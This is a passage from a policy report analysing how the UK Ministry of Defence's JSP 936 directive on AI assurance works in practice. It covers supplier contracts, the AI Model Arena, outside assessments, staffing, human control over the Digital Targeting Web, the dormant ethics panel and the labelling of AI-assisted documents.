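Producing this evidence is difficult when suppliers build on other people's work. The MOD must require suppliers to make "compelling arguments" that third-party software has not undermined confidence in the AI (para 201). The detector's supplier might start with a general image-recognition model that another company trained on pictures from the web. Read literally, paragraph 202 covers those pictures too, but the supplier may have no list of them. The team would have to find a different model or treat the gap as a managed departure from the rules.

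Contract terms affect what the MOD can do with a system later. Teams should consider terms that provide access to the data and algorithms as well as the finished model, and that make clear who owns each (para 203). Without the training data, the Army might have to go back to the supplier to adapt the system for snow. Teams should also check whether foreign export controls on data, algorithms or models could stop the MOD from modifying the system (para 204).

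The UK Ministry of Defence reported in October 2025 that its organisations urgently needed more consistent contract terms. They now have less time to negotiate those terms. In April 2026 the MOD opened a three-month route for buying software and AI, compared with a previous average of 6.5 years, according to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a report by the think tank CSIS.

Before the MOD published JSP 936, Powell and Oswald (2024) proposed a system card for national security AI that suppliers and government customers would complete together. Their brief includes a warning that assurance can become "a rubber-stamping exercise" unless buyers examine it closely.

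### The tools since 2024

The Defence AI Centre (DAIC) has since adopted a similar idea. Its AI Practitioner's Handbook calls for system cards and data cards alongside model cards, as Whittaker describes. The detector's model card could record that nobody had tested the detector in snow, but it would not cover the rest of the system, such as the camera and the analyst. The handbook's process map sets out what evidence to gather and when to refer a problem upwards.

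The UK Ministry of Defence reports that there is also a central AI Assurance Framework, which some organisations adapt to their own work. The Ministry says that turning high-level policy into guidance for specific uses "remains an ongoing task".

The AI Model Arena lets the MOD test suppliers' models directly. The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* (2025) describes a platform that can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security, using requirements such as those in JSP 936. The platform went live in March 2026, according to *AI in defence*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

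In September 2026 the MOD used the Arena for a project much like the hypothetical detector. Its tender notice, *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, invited suppliers to compete on detecting military objects for swarms of autonomous drones. The first stage was due to run for less than four weeks. Suppliers who reached the second stage would work with more representative data, and a third stage was to follow in early 2027.

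The Defence AI Centre expects the Arena's approach eventually to provide "the same insight as more intensive review techniques" in much less time. But it places the Arena before the fuller testing that precedes deployment, which is the safer way to use it. If 100 detectors each had a true miss rate of 1% and faced 300 cases, about five would finish without a miss by luck. Suppliers also receive feedback for improving their models, so the Arena's data works more like test data than verification data. A project team that chose one of those five detectors would still need new cases that its supplier had never seen.

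## What have outside assessors found?

As of early December 2026, nobody outside the Ministry of Defence (MOD) is known to have published an audit of a particular AI system against JSP 936. Assessors have instead read the directive closely, interviewed people who work with it, or obtained documents the MOD had not published. Their work is therefore better evidence about the directive and the MOD than about whether any particular system is dependable.

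### Applying the requirements

In a June 2026 paper, "AI Assurance in UK Defence: Challenges in Operationalising JSP 936", Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow carried out a structured interpretive review, a systematic reading of the directive's requirements. They identified eight areas of difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence and argument, the management of evidence, human-AI interaction and ethics. According to PulseAugur's summary of the paper, *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they concluded that JSP 936 is a foundation for governance, but that the MOD needs better methods, guidance and organisational capabilities to put it into practice.

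The directive contains some support for this conclusion. Teams that develop or buy military capability must apply the human factors process in another policy, JSP 912 (para 121). But the Ministry of Defence (MOD) acknowledges in a footnote that JSP 912 and its supporting standard do not specifically address AI. A team designing the analyst's screen for a tank detector would have to work out how the process applies to software whose behaviour changes with each retraining. The MOD's main software safety standard has a similar gap, because it covers no kind of AI other than machine learning (para 23).

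Managing the evidence is also hard. Teams must control versions of all the data that influences an AI's output as carefully as they control the AI itself (para 162). If a team retrained its detector every month, after a year it would have 12 models, each with its own training data, test results and approved conditions. If an analyst then reported that the detector had missed a tank, investigators would need to know which model the drone was running that day and which tests applied to it.

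The directive's text alone cannot show how often such problems delay real projects. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) is the best public source on this. It is a study from the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre, supported by Imperial College London. The researchers reviewed government guidance and public information on the assurance market, and held 15 interviews with officials and industry between August and October 2025.

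Their interviewees credited defence with "pockets of excellence" in assessing safety and performance generally, but called its AI assurance "nascent" and "in an exploratory phase". JSP 936 had been useful for "anchoring and orientating" conversations with the MOD and the Army, although people needed more detail. National security bodies fared better. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, built a tool called Bailo that stores a card describing each model and puts it through a technical review and a policy review. Defence is much larger, which tends to fragment its governance, and it is short of in-house experts and secure computing.

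These are the views of a few people. The 15 interviews also covered policing and national security, and the researchers cite a single interview for the remark about JSP 936. But the MOD also reported the same shortage of qualified staff in its review of the directive's first year, so the interviewees were probably not alone in noticing it.

Karner and colleagues found that the lack of detail in high-level guidance also leaves companies that sell assurance services unsure what criteria to assess a system against. One interviewee hoped that the government would set the criteria and thresholds, contractors and other outside firms would assure systems to that standard, and the government would then validate the result. This would at least stop suppliers from setting their own thresholds.

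### Expertise

The House of Commons Defence Committee concluded in a 2025 report that almost all areas of defence would benefit from AI. But its inquiry also found a shortage of AI staff and that AI expertise had limited influence on purchasing decisions, as Di Cooke notes in a 2026 brief for the think tank CSIS.

The directive acknowledges part of this problem. The Ministry of Defence had no set competency profiles for any AI-specific role when it published the directive (para 182). Where in-house competence is insufficient, teams must bring in outside organisations to supervise MOD staff and develop their skills (para 186).

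A team that lacks expertise is badly placed to judge whether an outside company has it. Karner and colleagues found that government bodies struggle to tell which assurance companies are good, partly because there is no certification scheme for them. Some bodies adapt their own processes instead.

The MOD has started to train its buyers. In March 2025 the first recruits joined a programme for commercial officers who buy experimental technology, and the department has developed a training package called "How to buy AI". The Defence AI Centre is also building a skills framework around five types of AI role. Cooke wants the framework to include procurement officers, with certificates and compulsory refresher courses. She would also train every procurement officer in the basics, because suppliers increasingly put AI into products that people don't usually think of as AI. An officer who does not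 recognise the AI in a maintenance contract will not ask for the evidence that JSP 936 requires.

### From the directive to the contract

Two of Cooke's six recommendations concern contracts. The MOD's standard conditions on intellectual property developed around patents, designs and technical documents, and do not cover training data or model weights. The duty to monitor AI in service has not led to concrete contract terms either. The table compares some of the directive's requirements with the terms Cooke recommends.

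| Subject | JSP 936 | Cooke's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Contract conditions "should consider" access to data, algorithms and models (para 203) | Set out the MOD's rights over each, and lodge copies with a neutral third party |
| Monitoring | Teams must monitor performance "at an appropriate rate" (para 180) | Fund monitoring and retraining for the system's whole life, with a protected budget |
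| Modification | Teams must have procedures for keeping behaviour acceptable (para 181) | Agree in advance what prompts a decision on retraining, and name who makes it |
| Supply chain | Teams must assure and document where training and test data came from (para 202) | Make suppliers disclose the models and components they build on, and the countries that host them |

The brief is sometimes inaccurate about the directive. Cooke refers to "JSP 936's right of access" to model weights, training data and evaluation code, but paragraph 203 contains no such right. It recommends considering access in contract conditions, as Cooke correctly quotes elsewhere in the brief. Cooke also says Part 1 sets the goal of becoming "an intelligent customer of AI", but that phrase does not appear in the public text.

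The MOD has a right of access only if its team negotiated one. A team that considered asking for the training data, but decided against it to save money, could still have followed paragraph 203. Cooke understates the problem by assuming that the MOD already has this right, and worries that a supplier might defeat it by failing, leaving the market or refusing to cooperate.

Two of Cooke's proposals would need some adjustment to fit the MOD's rules. The first is a faster route for requalifying a model after a routine update, such as retraining on fresh data from the same kind of operation. This could save a lot of paperwork, but the team would still have to repeat its earlier tests (para 172), because even retraining on familiar data can make a model lose something it had learned. The second is to have RAISOs take routine retraining decisions. The project's own risk owner seems a better choice,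 because the RAISO role is not meant to be operational or technical.

Cooke's most useful recommendation is that the Defence AI Centre should publish the minimum assurance it expects at each of the five risk ratings. The MOD has declined to provide a scale of dependability, and thinks it "neither possible nor appropriate" to prescribe how teams should resolve the differences between assuring AI and assuring traditional software (para 206). But a minimum need not prescribe much. For example, the MOD could require every system rated major or above to have verification data from a separate source, and let each project set its own performance target.

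The directive recommends basing the level of approval on residual risk, which is the risk that remains assuming the controls work. If the same rating also set the minimum evidence, a team that was too optimistic about its controls would get easier approval and need less evidence. Cooke does not discuss this problem. The MOD could avoid it by basing the minimum evidence on the risk before controls.

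Suppliers are already signing contracts. Cooke reports that 26 have places on a £900 million framework to provide AI decision support for ASGARD, an Army programme. If their contracts don't cover access to data or the cost of monitoring, the MOD will have to negotiate these terms later, when changing supplier is harder.

### "Autonomous by default, human by exception"

In November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on MOD slides about the Digital Targeting Web, a planned network linking the sensors that find targets with the commanders and weapons that can strike them. The slides contain the description "autonomous by default, human by exception".

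Whether this allows meaningful human control depends on which functions are autonomous. People could remain firmly in control if the network automatically passes images between units and suggests which weapon is in range, while an officer decides on every attack. It is much harder to argue that they are in control if the network selects and attacks targets unless somebody intervenes.

No paragraph of the directive requires a person to approve each attack. In a footnote to paragraph 35, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) says there must "always" be human involvement that suits the context and achieves meaningful control over an autonomous system's operation and effects. But the MOD defines an autonomous system as one that can choose a course of action without depending on human oversight (para 32). People can exercise some control in advance by limiting where, when and for what purpose the system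 acts, and paragraph 75 mentions constraints of this kind.

A warship might use AI to shoot down incoming missiles. The captain switches the system on during an attack, restricts it to fast objects approaching the ship and can switch it off again. There is no time for a sailor to approve each shot, but the captain has decided what the system may destroy. Such limits would be much harder to write for a network that looks for rocket launchers in a town, where a launcher under a sheet may look like a farm lorry.

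Another problem with leaving humans to handle the exceptions is that their control then depends on the network being uncertain when it is wrong. Suppose it proposes 1,000 attacks and refers the 20 it is least certain about to an officer. If it has mistaken five lorries for launchers with high confidence, those five will probably be among the other 980. The officer has the authority to stop those attacks but no reason to look at them.

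The project's account of where humans are involved (para 58) and its analysis of how people and AI divide the work (para 125) would be much better evidence than a slogan. A slide may also describe an ambition that the department later changes. The public evidence is not yet enough to conclude that the Digital Targeting Web breaches JSP 936.

Teams must also consider how connected systems might fail together (para 82), even if each has been approved separately. For example, a drone's software might label a vehicle "possible launcher, 60%", and the next system might record only "launcher". Both could pass their own tests, yet the officer receiving the result would not know that the identification was uncertain. Competitions such as the Defence AI Centre's Model Arena are of limited help here because, as Karner and colleagues point out, AI is difficult to test this way once it is part of a larger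 platform or a system of systems.

The policy may change. In May 2026, the Financial Times article *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that ministers were re-examining the 2022 commitment to "context-appropriate human involvement" in selecting and engaging targets. Some officials wanted that involvement to be optional. The armed forces minister, Al Carns, said there must be a human in the loop, but also "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required".

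Whether Carns's position fits the present rules depends on which human decisions count. A commander who sets tight limits before an attack is involved in the system's use, which might satisfy the footnote in JSP 936. The 2022 commitment is more demanding because it specifically concerns selecting and engaging targets. Making human involvement truly optional would conflict with both.

*Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), published by the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, criticises the MOD for failing to record civilian harm. JSP 936 requires teams to assess an AI system's impact on civilians and monitor its performance in use. If an attack kills a lorry driver but is recorded as destroying a launcher, the system's performance figures improve, and retraining on that record would train it to repeat the mistake.

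### The ethics panel

The Bureau also reported that the MOD's AI Ethics Advisory Panel had not met since December 2025. The panel had met ten times by October of that year, according to the MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

The directive's numbered paragraphs do not mention the panel, so they do not require it to meet, and the table of approvals does not list it. The panel's influence over JSP 936 was limited even when it was active. At the May 2024 meeting, the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) told members that it wanted their advice on putting Part 1 into practice, "rather than taking feedback on the text". Without meetings, the MOD has lost a source of advice, but the panel could not have stopped a project.

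The timing is still poor because, since the panel last met, ministers have been reconsidering how far humans must be involved in targeting, and the two-year review of JSP 936 has fallen due. The MOD created the panel for questions like these. Officials may have consulted individual members, but experts can challenge one another at a panel meeting, and outsiders can read in the published minutes what the MOD was asking.

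The MOD accepts that defence must be "seen to be ethical", with as much transparency as security allows (para 95). In *Britain's military AI revolution*, Overton (2026) argues that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards raise concerns about human control. Security can explain why the MOD withholds a targeting system's design, but not why an advisory panel whose earlier minutes were public should stop meeting.

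### Labels without a count

The directive requires AI-assisted documents within its scope to carry a label (para 40), but the MOD does not centrally track the use of AI in policy documents, according to a freedom of information reply reported by Thomas.

In a note under the foreword of JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence discloses that "an AI/Human partnership" helped to produce the foreword and cover page, and that humans alone wrote and reviewed the rest.

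Paragraph 40 requires a label on each product but not a central list, so the freedom of information finding does not show whether staff are following the rule. The MOD would be equally unable to produce a count if every AI-assisted policy paper in the department carried a label or if hardly any did.

The exemption for common office tools makes compliance harder to check. If an official uses Copilot to tidy up a paper and the result is low-risk, the directive does not apply and the paper needs no label. A reader who finds no label therefore cannot tell whether the author avoided AI, used it under the exemption or ignored the rule.

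It is reasonable for individual staff to verify AI output themselves in low-risk work, but when AI supports important or risky decisions, a relevant expert should make additional checks (para 180). For example, an official who asks a chatbot to summarise the law on detaining prisoners may not know enough law to spot an error in the summary.

A central register of every AI-assisted document would be a lot of work for little benefit, since most of the documents would be harmless. The MOD could learn more by sampling, say, 200 policy papers that went to ministers, asking the writers how they used AI, and comparing their answers with the labels. If 60 papers needed a label and only 15 had one, the department would know the rule was not working.
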